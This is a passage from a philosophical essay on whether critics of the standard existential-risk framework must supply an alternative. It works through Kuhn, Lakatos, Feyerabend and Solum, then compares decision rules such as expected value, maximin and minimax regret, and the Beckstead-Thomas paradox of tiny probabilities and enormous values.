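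Every paradigm faces some results that do not fit it. In the chapter "The Response to Crisis", Kuhn argues that such results can drive a scientist out of science, but cannot by themselves lead anyone to drop the paradigm and continue doing research. He thinks that once a field has found its first paradigm, nobody can do research in it without one. He writes that "to reject one paradigm without simultaneously substituting another is to reject science itself," and adds that doing so reflects on the scientist, not on the paradigm.

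Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, complained that Kuhn had turned scientific change into a "mystical conversion", but he reached a similar conclusion by a more careful argument. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he distinguishes refuting a theory from rejecting it. Kepler's elliptical orbits conflicted with Descartes's theory that vortices carry the planets round the sun, but astronomers rejected that theory only because of Newton's. Mercury's orbit later conflicted with Newton's theory, which they rejected only because of Einstein's. Lakatos is best remembered for a blunter version, that there is no falsification before a better theory.

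His reason is that every experiment tests several theories at once. He imagines that astronomers at Jodrell Bank, a radio observatory in England, track the satellites of a distant radio star and find them in positions that contradict the best theory of gravity. But the astronomers needed a theory of radio optics to work out those positions, so the result shows only that the two theories cannot both be right. To decide which one is wrong, the astronomers have to compare possible repairs.

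Critics of the standard approach face the same difficulty. Total utilitarianism, Bostrom's estimate of the future population and the rule of maximising expected value together imply that a tiny reduction in risk is worth more than a billion lives. Anyone who finds this absurd can change the values, the estimate or the rule, but the absurdity alone gives no reason to choose one over another. A critic who only points it out has shown that something must change, but has not done the larger task of working out what to change and how.

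The history of astronomy gives little support to the idea that critics should keep quiet until they have a replacement. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed, and Einstein explained why in 1915. In the 56 years between, astronomers were right to take the discrepancy seriously and to keep using Newton's theory, which predicted almost everything else in the sky. The standard approach to existential risk has no similar record of successful predictions.

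Kuhn's claim is even harder to turn into a duty. Paul Feyerabend, who argued with him for many hours at Berkeley, could never tell whether Kuhn was describing scientists or advising them. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend mocks the description by applying it to safebreakers. They too take their methods for granted and spend their careers solving puzzles, and when a job goes wrong their colleagues blame the safebreaker, not the tools. Feyerabend adds that safebreakers know their aim is money, but Kuhn never discusses the aim of science. Unless we know that aim, we can't conclude that scientists should stick to a paradigm just because they do.

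Several social scientists told Feyerabend they had learned from Kuhn how to make their field scientific, by restricting criticism and reducing the number of comprehensive theories to one. But Kuhn's claim that scientists cannot reject one paradigm without accepting another applies only after a field has found its first paradigm. A field whose members still disagree about what an existential risk is may not have reached that point. Philosophers also dispute whether the claim fits Kuhn's favourite example, the Copernican revolution, since astronomers may have given up on the old system before they settled on a new one.

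### A proverb with several meanings

In *It Takes a Theory to Beat a Theory*, the legal theorist Lawrence Solum (2012) explains the proverb in his title, which is often heard at law faculty workshops. The earliest use he could find in legal writing is in a 1983 article by Richard Epstein. The basic idea is that we use the best theory we have, so showing that it has faults is not enough to displace it. Solum shows that people use the proverb to make several different arguments.

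One argument for requiring a replacement is about practice. Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, defended originalism, the view that judges should read the Constitution as people understood it when they adopted it. He wrote that telling a judge to be a "non-originalist" is about as useful as telling a voter to vote "non-Reagan". The judge has a case to decide and must read the Constitution in some way. Solum's version is that only another practice can replace a practice.

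Another version of the proverb is about explanation. The economist George Stigler used it in his 1982 Nobel lecture to defend the economic theory of regulation. He admitted that the theory was primitive and its triumphs "not overwhelming", but said researchers would keep using it until a sceptic showed them another way to study the problem. Solum also describes a version about values, in which only a better theory of justice can displace one that already has plausible support, such as John Rawls's.

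These arguments concern different parts of the existential risk framework. Stigler's applies to the estimates, but it requires a theory that has already explained something. Ord's one-in-six estimate explains no observations, and nobody can check it for a century. The argument about values is weakened because several rivals to total utilitarianism also have plausible support, so a critic can adopt one of them without inventing anything. Scalia's argument is the most serious for existential risk, because governments and foundations are already spending money to reduce it and have to decide what to do next.

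Solum also lists replies to the proverb. A critic can say that the target was an argument, not a theory, and arguments fail if a premise is false or the conclusion does not follow. Another reply is that there is no theory to beat. Some reviewers of Cremer and Kemp's paper told them that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or that it was not dominant if it did. Anyone who thinks the approach does not exist cannot also ask them to replace it. But this reply also creates a problem for Cremer and Kemp. They describe the approach as an "ideal type" that individual writers fit only partly, so any of those writers can easily say that the criticism is about somebody else.

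Another reply is that the subject may not need a single theory. Solum quotes the legal scholar Daniel Farber, who accuses economists of envying physics and suggests biology as a better model. Biologists share the theory of evolution, but they do not expect to deduce the details of an organism from it. Research on global catastrophes could work similarly, with astronomers studying asteroids and epidemiologists studying pandemics by their own methods. Funders would lose the common measure that now lets them compare an asteroid survey with a vaccine programme.

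### Why should the existing framework have the advantage?

Solum's most useful reply is to ask why the existing theory should stand until someone defeats it, as the proverb assumes. The theory's defenders have to justify that assumption.

Defenders of the standard framework might point to how widely it is used. Cremer and Kemp found that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while one of the few papers to propose another way of thinking about existential risk had 24. But researchers tend to adopt the first vocabulary they are given, and several of the field's main funders like the approach, so we would expect a similar gap even if the approach were mistaken. A better reason to keep the framework is that researchers who changed it would have to redo their comparisons and might find it harder to understand each other. That justifies asking for more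 than a trivial improvement, but it is not evidence that the framework is correct.

It is also unclear which view is the existing one. Among researchers on existential risk it may be Bostrom's, but in a finance ministry it is not. Officials set pandemic spending through a mix of last year's budget, legal duties, ordinary cost-benefit analysis and public pressure, and few have tried to account for 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom's followers are the challengers there, and if their arguments fail, officials can still decide in their usual way, despite its faults.

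Other principles assign the burden of proof regardless of which view came first. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* opens with Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about less important matters. On this principle, people who predict a catastrophe carry the burden.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* places the burden of proof on those who would run the risk. The paper discusses the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator that some people feared might cause a disaster. It argues that physicists cannot defensibly assume that every interesting experiment must go ahead and then use risk analysis to justify that assumption, though it concedes that stricter limits might delay or prevent some experiments. This principle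 conflicts with Sagan's less than it seems to, because Sagan's concerns what we should believe and this one concerns what we should do while we are unsure.

Cremer and Kemp say that reviewers held them to a much higher standard than writers closer to the orthodox view. They say their case for democracy was "heavily contested" despite the evidence they cited, while the field had readily adopted other ideas on much thinner evidence. Their examples are differential technological development and a scheme that ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Outsiders cannot check the complaint about the reviews because the reviews are private. If it is accurate, the orthodox ideas have had an advantage that nobody justified. The remedy would be to test those ideas just as hard, though the case for democracy might still need more evidence.

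### What critics can do without a replacement

Some criticisms of a framework don't require a replacement. A reader can notice with arithmetic alone that one of Bostrom's results is far too small. Thorstad's algebra shows that if the risk stays constant, people can't justify paying to reduce it by saying that it is high, as they often do. He doesn't need an opinion about how people should spend their money to show this.

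The person who criticizes a framework can also be different from the person who builds its replacement. A statistician might show in a few weeks that a survey cannot support the conclusions drawn from it, while a whole field could take decades to develop a better way of assessing the risk. If only people with a replacement were allowed to object, the bad survey would stay in use until then. Cremer and Kemp relied on this division of labour when they told readers with strong opinions on the questions their paper left open to write their own papers.

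The political philosopher Raymond Geuss raises a different worry in his essay *Must Criticism Be Constructive?*, that the demand for constructive criticism can protect whatever already exists. This can happen when the people in charge decide what counts as constructive. Suppose a foundation's charter requires it to maximise the expected number of future lives. If a critic offers a better estimate of the future population, the staff can use it at once. If the critic says they should stop adding up future lives, the staff may call this unconstructive because it gives them nothing to do within the charter. They would then consider only criticisms that leave the charter unchanged.

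But some people ask for an alternative because they accept the criticism and still have to make a decision, not because they want to defend the existing framework. An engineer who is told that her bridge has a dangerous crack may ask what to do about it because she believes the warning and has to decide whether to close the road. Her question is reasonable even if the person who found the crack cannot design bridges.

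### How rivals expose faults

Lakatos argued that scientists need a rival theory before they can retire an existing one, but Feyerabend thought they need rivals much earlier, to help them find out what is wrong with the existing theory.

He begins by defending what he calls the principle of tenacity, that scientists should pick the most promising theory and stick to it even when it faces considerable difficulties, because theories can improve and experimental results can be misleading. The physicist Dayton Miller, for example, repeated a famous experiment on the speed of light and got results that conflicted with relativity. Nobody explained them satisfactorily for about 25 years, and by then the great physicist Hendrik Lorentz had long since given up in despair. A scientist who had abandoned relativity because of Miller's results would have made a mistake.

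A scientist who follows tenacity can excuse any awkward result, and so may never find a reason to change theories. Feyerabend thought the only solution was to use several mutually inconsistent theories at the same time. What counts as evidence depends partly on other theories that people take for granted. A test of Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves, for example, relied on assumptions about the atmosphere, how objects move and how the telescope works. If everyone makes the same assumptions, they may not notice that the theory looks good or bad because of them.

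This can happen when researchers study volcanoes. Ord considers supervolcanoes, whose eruptions are large enough to threaten humanity directly. A researcher who ranks volcanoes by the size of the eruption will give little attention to the smaller ones. Cremer and Kemp point out that a smaller eruption could still be catastrophic if it struck vulnerable infrastructure and the failures spread. They cite a scheme by Avin and colleagues that classifies global catastrophic risks by the critical system under threat, the way the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. Researchers who use that scheme have to ask which systems lie near which volcanoes, which they would have no reason to ask if they ranked volcanoes only by size.

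Avin's scheme does this without being a complete framework. It offers no alternative to Bostrom's definition of existential risk and no rule for choosing between policies. A rival framework can therefore be useful before it is finished, and even if it turns out to be worse overall. This is a good reason for funders to support several approaches at once, but it does not mean that each critic must offer one. Requiring critics to have a finished replacement would exclude the unfinished rivals that Feyerabend thought science needed.

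### Belief and action

Someone who thinks the evidence is poor can suspend judgment about whether a risk is high or low. But an official deciding whether to fund a programme cannot stay neutral in the same way, because refusing the money is one of the options. Delaying the decision also has consequences, which depend on how quickly the danger is growing and how much more people will know next year.

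Ord's estimate of one in six shows the difference. Cremer and Kemp, like Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that anyone can check such figures. They also question whether his method justifies the scientific authority that numbers carry with the public. They say his estimate for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, which they doubt can show whether AI is an existential risk. Suppose they are right and the figure has no support.

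Rejecting a framework does not show that the risk is zero. Zero would be a far more confident claim than one in six and would need far better evidence. The lack of a new figure does not justify keeping the old one either, because "we do not know" is a reasonable position. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* suggests a middle course of ranking the methods behind such estimates and stating how confident people are in each result. A report that followed this advice might still give the figure as one in six but label it low confidence.

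None of this sets next year's budget. Suppose a ministry in a country of 60 million people is considering a £60 million programme to prevent human extinction. Its advisers think the programme would remove a hundredth of next year's risk, whatever that risk is, and the ministry normally pays up to £2 million to prevent one death. If the chance of extinction next year is *p*, the number of deaths the programme prevents within the country, in expectation, is

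60,000,000 × 0.01 × *p* = 600,000*p*.

At £2 million each, these are worth £1.2 trillion × *p*, so the programme is worth its £60 million cost if *p* is above 1 in 20,000.

A risk of one in six per century, spread evenly, is about 1 in 550 per year. Ord's figure covers more than extinction, so 1 in 550 is too high for *p*, but the programme would pass even if the true figure were thirty times lower. Showing that one in six is unsupported therefore does not show that the ministry should cancel the programme. A critic who wants it cancelled could argue that the yearly risk is below 1 in 20,000, or that the programme would remove much less than a hundredth of the risk. The advisers' estimate of a hundredth may well be as poorly supported as Ord's one in six.

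The calculation leaves out future generations, so people who reject longtermism can still use it. But it multiplies probabilities by values, and a critic may think nobody should do that with probabilities this uncertain. That may be right, but the official still has to enter an amount in the budget, even if it is zero. The critic could suggest keeping last year's figure while the ministry investigates, or moving the money to another programme whose effects are easier to measure. Neither suggestion requires a new theory of existential risk, although the critic should be able to say why it is better than funding the original programme.

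Advice not to do something is sometimes complete. A critic who opposes making every citizen wear one of Bostrom's surveillance tags is advising governments to leave people untagged, which they can do immediately. They may lose some protection, and a defender of the tags can reasonably ask how much, but the critic doesn't need to invent another surveillance system before rejecting this one. Advice not to rely on the one-in-six estimate is incomplete because it leaves the budget undecided.

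### The request for a comparison

Cremer and Kemp say they will not compare the techno-utopian approach with alternatives, but in the same sentence they say it is prone to "an especially high level of response risk". A level can be especially high only in comparison with something else, so they have made a comparative claim without comparing the approach with anything.

Cremer and Kemp do offer part of an alternative framework. They object that Bostrom's definition rules out permanently giving up dangerous technology. That objection would not apply to an approach concerned only with extinction, which leaves more options open. But this difference does not show that people who worried only about extinction would use fewer emergency powers in practice. The American nuclear secrecy that Cremer and Kemp criticise grew out of fear of war, long before Bostrom wrote anything.

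Cremer and Kemp could not find a coherent alternative, which is one obstacle to a full comparison. They knew of a few other frameworks, including Avin's scheme and one by Liu and colleagues that divides risk into hazards, vulnerabilities and exposure, but none redefined existential risk. In the 2024 anthology version of their paper, they still write that there appears to be no coherent alternative. But that version also repeats the citation count from May 2021, so it is not good evidence that they had searched again.

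Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, read a draft of Cremer and Kemp's paper. They say he advised them to concentrate on one section and also to compare the approach with "all (?) potential alternatives" (the question mark is theirs). They thought the two suggestions were in tension and alike only in that following either would produce a paper that was no longer a critique. After another participant in the discussion hinted that Ó hÉigeartaigh might be the anonymous critic Rubi, he joined and denied it. He said he had seen only a draft, which he imagined they had since greatly improved. He was on leave and did not discuss his advice, so Cremer and Kemp's account of it is the only one.

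If he did ask for a comparison with every possible alternative, he asked too much, because nobody could complete one and Cremer and Kemp had just reported that the alternatives barely existed. But the two pieces of advice are compatible if he meant something more modest. Cremer and Kemp could have examined only response risk, comparing a few policies that governments might adopt against one dangerous technology, such as a moratorium, a treaty with inspections and a programme of defensive research. For each, they could have asked how much emergency power it requires and what happened when governments tried something similar. This would still have been a critique, and it would have tested their claim that the standard approach is unusually dangerous.

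Defenders of effective altruism make a similar demand of other critics. In a debate with Peter Singer, the philosopher Alice Crary objected that human lives are too complicated for the numerical measures that effective altruists use to choose charities. One defender replied afterwards, "What is the alternative supposed to be?" The defender argued that every way of giving leaves something out, and that people who give to whatever seems good to them leave out far more than people who study the costs and benefits.

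This is a good reply to the objection as stated. A fault that affects every option equally gives us no reason to prefer one of them. Cremer and Kemp recognise this in their conclusion, where they separate the problems that any study of existential risk would face from those they blame on the techno-utopian approach. For example, any classification of risks will be partly arbitrary, so they cannot hold that against Bostrom alone. The charge that his definition rules out a permanent halt to dangerous technology is different, since another definition could avoid it.

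The defender's question has more force for charity than for existential risk. Malaria nets have a record of saving lives, and defenders credit effective altruist projects with saving some 200,000. A critic who wants donors to stop paying for nets should say what they ought to fund instead and why it would do more good. The standard approach to existential risk has no such record, but its defenders can still ask what a foundation should do with the money it has set aside.

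That practical question is the only part of the demand that critics must answer, and they must answer it only if they tell someone to change a policy, not if they just say that a definition is vague or a number is unsupported. Their answer has to compare the options on the point they criticised. Defenders have the same obligation. Cremer and Kemp need to make this comparison if they want governments to prefer bans to differential development, and Ord needs to make it because he recommends research on safe AI over delay. The answer can be much smaller than a framework. A foundation that stops believing the one-in-six estimate could fund malaria nets this year, or keep the money until it knows more, and critics could defend either choice without defining existential risk.

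## What can replace expected value as a rule for choosing?

A ministry that stops maximising expected value still has to choose between its options. Decision theorists have developed several other rules, some of which require no probabilities. We can compare them by applying each one to the same decision.

Suppose a government can let development of a new technology continue, require moderate safeguards, or halt the work. Nobody knows whether the technology will turn out to be benign or dangerous. The "benign" and "dangerous" columns below give the value of each result on an invented scale, where 0 is a catastrophe.

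| Option | Benign world | Dangerous world | Expected value at a 30% chance of danger | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Moderate safeguards | 90 | 60 | 81 | 60 | 10 |
| Halt | 65 | 70 | 66.5 | 65 | 35 |

If *p* is the chance that the world is dangerous, carrying on has an expected value of 100 − 100*p*, safeguards 90 − 30*p* and a halt 65 + 5*p*. Carrying on has the highest expected value when *p* is below 1/7, safeguards when it is between 1/7 and 5/7, and a halt when it is above 5/7.

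The government therefore doesn't need an exact probability. Advisers who put the chance of danger at 20% and at 60% would both recommend safeguards. But an adviser who put it at 5% would recommend carrying on, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can show which adviser to believe.

### Rules without probabilities

Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, favours the halt because it guarantees 65. The rule needs no probabilities, but it takes no account of any result except each option's worst. Even if safeguards were worth 10,000 in the benign world and all its advisers agreed that the chance of danger was one in a billion, a government that followed maximin would still choose the halt to gain five points in the worst case.

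John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only unusual situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about getting more than the guaranteed minimum, and could suffer an intolerable result under the other options. The government in the table may have no reliable probabilities, but most governments would care about the 25 points that a halt gives up in the benign world, and a result of 60 is not intolerable.

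A catastrophic precautionary principle is narrower than maximin. It requires people to take precautions against a credible threat of catastrophe, even when they cannot estimate its probability, as long as the precautions don't create another such threat. In the table, it rules out carrying on, but the government must choose between safeguards and a halt on other grounds.

The condition about new threats is meant to address response risk, but it can rule out every option when all of them could end badly. For example, halting work on AI might leave a country without a tool that would have stopped an engineered pandemic. If the threats from the pandemic and from AI are both credible, the principle forbids both halting and continuing. The government could ask which threat is more credible, but that would mean estimating probabilities again.

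An option's regret in a given world is how far it falls short of the best result available there. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the dangerous world, carrying on gives 0 when a halt would have given 70, so its regret is 70. Safeguards never fall more than 10 short in either world, and they have the smallest maximum regret, so the rule chooses them. This seems sensible, and people who practise robust satisficing, which means looking for an option that does well enough across many plausible futures, would probably agree.

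But what minimax regret recommends can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme of defences, worth 0 in the benign world and 100 in the dangerous one. The best result in the dangerous world rises from 70 to 100, so the regret of safeguards there rises from 10 to 40. The largest regret of a halt is still 35, in the benign world. Minimax regret now favours the halt, although the values of safeguards and the halt have not changed. A lobbyist who wanted a halt could therefore get one by proposing a programme that he knew the government would reject.

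### Ranges of probability

Advisers who cannot agree on one probability may still agree on a range. Suppose they put the chance of danger between 5% and 40%. Under a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the chooser finds each option's lowest expected value across the range, then picks the option for which that value is highest. The lowest values are 60 for carrying on, 78 for safeguards and 65.25 for a halt, so the government requires safeguards.

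Expected value and maximin are the two extremes of this rule. If the range shrinks to a single number, the government maximises expected value. If it widens to span 0 to 100%, the government follows maximin and chooses the halt.

But someone has to set the range. If it ran from 1% to 10%, carrying on would beat safeguards by 90 to 87. An adviser who wants safeguards can get them just by insisting that 40% is possible, and the other advisers may find that figure as hard to refute as Ord's one in six.

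In *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff calls Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule probably the best-known alternative for uncertain probabilities, but he also warns that people who follow such rules will sometimes avoid even free information.

Suppose you can have either 40 for certain, or 100 if a fair coin has landed heads. You choose the coin, which has an expected value of 50. Before you commit, someone who has seen the coin and a face-down playing card offers to tell you whether they "match", meaning heads with a black card or tails with a red one. You have no idea how likely the card is to be black. If the coin and card match, heads is exactly as likely as a black card, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. If they don't match, heads is as likely as a red card, which could also be anything. Whatever you hear, the coin's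 lowest expected value falls to 0 and you switch to the 40, so you would pay not to hear the answer.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another proposal is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and its modern supporters defend it mainly as a way to avoid fanaticism.

Such a threshold doesn't change the choice in the table, because someone who maximises expected value would already carry on when the chance of danger is that low. But suppose that carrying on in the dangerous world were worth minus one million instead of 0. Maximising expected value would then mean requiring safeguards whenever the chance of danger was above about 1 in 100,000. If the chance were 1 in 20,000, a government that maximised expected value would require safeguards, but one that used the threshold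 would carry on.

One alternative is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls the usual version of this rule "fatally flawed", because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI disaster is above the threshold, but a 1 in 100,000 chance is below it. If we describe the disaster as a hundred separate scenarios, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, the rule ignores them all.

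Tail discounting orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. The choice no longer depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, but the results near the threshold for ignoring a probability are very strange. If a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives fell a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, it would be no better than a chance of creating one life that was just above it.

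With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, neither version would stop Bostrom's argument for tiny reductions in risk. He gives extinction and a vast future substantial probabilities, and only the amount by which a project changes them is tiny. Applying the threshold to that change instead could lead donors to dismiss gifts that together would achieve a great deal. If a million donors gave equal amounts to a programme that cut the risk by one percentage point, each donor's share would be 1 in 100 million, so each would conclude that their gift was worthless.

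Cremer and Kemp suggest either a simple threshold or a "plausibility assessment" to keep the field from spending resources on highly improbable or fictional events. They discuss a problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. If the victim gives the claim any probability above zero, a large enough promise seems to justify handing over the wallet. According to Cremer and Kemp, scholars usually reply that the risk from advanced AI is too large for this problem to matter. Even if that is true, it doesn't settle what to do about less likely dangers.

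Cremer and Kemp define a plausible pathway to extinction as one that is consistent with our background knowledge. This test needs no numbers, which is useful under deep uncertainty, and the wizard fails it. But anything our knowledge can't rule out is consistent with it, so the speculative AI scenarios they object to would pass. The test can exclude magic, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend on a scenario that remains. Cremer and Kemp offer it only as a pragmatic way to draw a line while theorists keep working, and say they know of no consistent and practical answer to fanaticism.

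### The devil's offers

The trouble with thresholds is part of a more general problem, which Beckstead and Thomas introduce with a story. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99% and otherwise nothing. He then offers 100 years at 99% of that probability, and goes on in the same way, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 1%. (In the original story each cut is only 0.1%, so the devil needs 50,000 swaps to do what he does here in 5,000.)

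| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 97.03% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 37% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 5,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks worth accepting, since it makes the expected number of years almost ten times larger. But if you accept all 5,000, you give up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

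Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- It is *reckless* if, for any certain payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some larger payoff at that probability is better.
- It is *timid* if there are cases in which no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- It is *intransitive* if it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

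The proof follows the story. If a theory is not timid, then at every step the devil can find a payoff large enough to make the next ticket better than the last, even if he has to multiply the years by more than ten. By repeating this, he can make the probability as low as he likes. If the theory is also transitive, the final ticket must be better than the certain year, which makes the theory reckless. The proof also works if each step cuts the probability by a millionth of a percent instead of 1%, or if the payoffs are lives saved.

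Some of the rules in this section are reckless and others are timid. Expected value is reckless unless there is an upper limit to how valuable a payoff can be, and total utilitarians recognise no such limit. The rule for ranges is the same as expected value when the probabilities are known, as in the devil's offers, so it is reckless too. Maximin is timid because even the first swap introduces a possibility of dying tonight, and under this rule no number of extra years can compensate for that. Tail discounting is timid at its threshold. Minimax regret is reckless, although it sounds cautious. Someone choosing between the first ticket and the last could miss out on 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ years by keeping the first but could lose only one year by taking the last, so the rule favours the last ticket, however unlikely the larger loss is.

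Timidity about your own lifespan may not seem so bad, since you might not care much whether you live for a million years or a billion. Francis points out in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, that timidity is much harder to accept when the payoffs are other people's lives.

Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a raffle that has a 10% chance of activating a machine that will save 1,000 people. A timid theory might rank this raffle at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Suppose the machine is redesigned to save 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance of failing and saving only 999. That is surely an improvement. Each further redesign keeps the same 1% chance of failure, but the machine saves ten times as many people if it works and one fewer if it fails. After 1,000 redesigns, it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people if it works and nobody if it fails, so the raffle offers a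 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people. The timid theory ranks this no higher than the original raffle, even though every redesign was an improvement.

The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good the world can be. But people who do this can still bet on very unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was just as good in the past, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that earlier generations forged the records. If the records are accurate, the world is already close to the limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost no value. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, could therefore be better, because in that case the world is further from the limit and helping them adds more.

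Recklessness has problems of its own. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than a guaranteed hundred years, the same chance of living forever must be better too. Someone reckless about years of life must therefore prefer any chance of eternal life, however small, to any guaranteed finite lifespan. Beckstead and Thomas are not sure how much this would change ordinary decisions.

Maximizing expected value also leads to a problem when a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone following the rule would therefore want to exchange any prize they won for another go.

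Some philosophers recommend giving up transitivity, which avoids the choice between recklessness and timidity. But if you preferred each of the devil's tickets to the one before it, and also preferred the first to the last, he could charge you a little for every swap and again to get the first ticket back.

### Doing without a formal rule

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values Are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds to the paradox that people can set decision theory aside when it leads to paradoxes or bad results, as they have managed without it for almost all of history. That is reasonable advice for someone who has to choose today, but it doesn't remove the paradox. A dying person with no theory still has to accept or refuse each ticket. If they would refuse some swap however many years the devil added, they are being timid, even if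 they never state a general rule.

Vaden Masrani, a blogger influenced by the philosopher Karl Popper, rejects any use of expected value for the far future. In 2020 he criticised a paper in which Greaves and MacAskill supposed that there would be 10¹⁵ future people and that $1 billion of grants could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%. On these figures, a $10,000 share of the grants would save 100,000 lives in expectation, while the same money given to a malaria charity would save about three. Masrani objects that the calculation puts invented figures for AI on a par with carefully measured effects of malaria nets. Even if the supposed effect of the AI grants were 10,000 times too high, the $10,000 share would still save ten lives in expectation, more than the malaria charity would.

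That objection is good, but Masrani's mathematical argument is weaker. He claims that the expected size of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures: one in which somebody shouts "1", another in which somebody shouts "2", and so on. He thinks we can't say what share of them ends in extinction because there is no natural way to count them. MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, answers that longtermists don't depend on infinities, and that the argument "proves too much" because it would rule out predictions that we can plainly make. Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum*, says this was by far the most common reply, and that people who thought he was wrong couldn't agree on where the mistake was.

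The mistake seems to be treating a probability as a count of futures. A forecaster can divide the possibilities into two groups, depending on whether humanity survives the century, and give each group a probability. Dividing a group further, for example by what somebody shouts, does not change its total probability. The forecaster's number is meaningful, though it may still be a poor guess.

MichaelA also says that Masrani was wrong to claim that Greaves and MacAskill never question expected value, since they discuss several alternatives. David Manheim, in the same discussion, thought Masrani had expressed his criticisms badly but that some were valid. For example, a naive calculation leaves out how uncertain the estimates are and the value of learning more before acting. People who maximise expected value can correct both omissions without giving up their rule.

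Masrani's other argument comes from Popper. The course of history depends partly on future discoveries, and nobody can know those in advance, so nobody can predict the course of history. Max Daniel, of the Future of Humanity Institute, replied that scientists do forecast the climate decades ahead, and that forecasting AI is harder but not different in kind. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani answers that climate scientists rely on physical laws, which always hold, whereas AI forecasters extrapolate trends, which can stop.

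This difference is real but smaller than Masrani suggests. The climate in 2100 also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, which physical laws don't determine. And a government can't conclude that a trend will stop just because it can. Popper accepted predictions about what would happen under particular conditions. The payoffs in the government's table are predictions of this kind, because they describe what each policy would lead to if the technology were dangerous or benign. Popper's argument is a problem only for someone who claims to know how likely the technology is to be dangerous.

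Popper advised fighting the worst evils that people already suffer, such as poverty and disease, instead of aiming at an ideal future society. Ben Chugg, who hosts a podcast with Masrani, develops this into an alternative to longtermism. He argues that people make progress by trying solutions and correcting what goes wrong, and that they lose the feedback they need if they ignore the next hundred or thousand years. He wants people to keep working to prevent nuclear war and pandemics, because these dangers already exist and the case for reducing them does not depend on how many people will live in the future.

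This approach works well when people can correct their mistakes, but it is much less helpful for extinction, which leaves nobody to correct them. Chugg could reply that most dangers first cause smaller incidents that serve as warnings, such as a laboratory leak that infects a few people. His approach still gives no rule for deciding how seriously to take such a warning or how much to spend on it.

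Freitas-Groff agrees with Masrani that we should avoid utopianism, but he defends expected value. Someone unsure whether a probability is 1% or 3% can use the average, 2%. Uncertainty about the probabilities would undermine the longtermist calculation only if those probabilities tended to be much lower for larger possible futures. He adds that the rival rules may still support longtermism. Someone using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would plan for the most pessimistic probabilities, and he thinks they would probably try to prevent suffering in the far future.

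Whether he is right depends on the range. Suppose the future holds 10¹⁶ lives and a project lowers the probability of extinction by between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸. Even at the bottom of the range, it saves 10,000 lives in expectation, which may be enough to justify it. But if the project might also *raise* the probability by 10⁻¹², the lowest expected value is a loss of 10,000 lives, and under the rule it should not be funded. Critics who think that safety projects can backfire could therefore use this rule to reject many of them, though they would also have to accept that following it can mean avoiding information.

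The faults in these rival rules don't show that expected value is correct. It is itself reckless unless value has a limit, and it needs probabilities that may be little better than guesses. But critics can't reject it just because it gives an absurd answer in some extreme case, since Beckstead and Thomas have shown that every transitive rule gives one somewhere. They have to argue that their own rule does better in the decisions people actually face.

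A government choosing between the options in the table will never face odds as small as those on the devil's five-thousandth ticket, so it can maximise expected value without worrying much about recklessness. Its problem is that its advisers disagree about whether the chance of danger is 5% or 30%. But a foundation choosing between malaria nets and a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in the risk of extinction faces a choice much more like the one on the deathbed, and must decide whether to be reckless or timid.

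## Can an organisation's procedures do the work of a theory?

Few organisations that deal with catastrophic risks have adopted a decision theory. Most rely instead on procedures in which staff draw up options, somebody models them, a committee debates them and an official signs off on the decision. If some of these procedures are good enough, an organisation may be able to act sensibly before anyone settles the dispute over expected value.

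### Choosing well and deciding well

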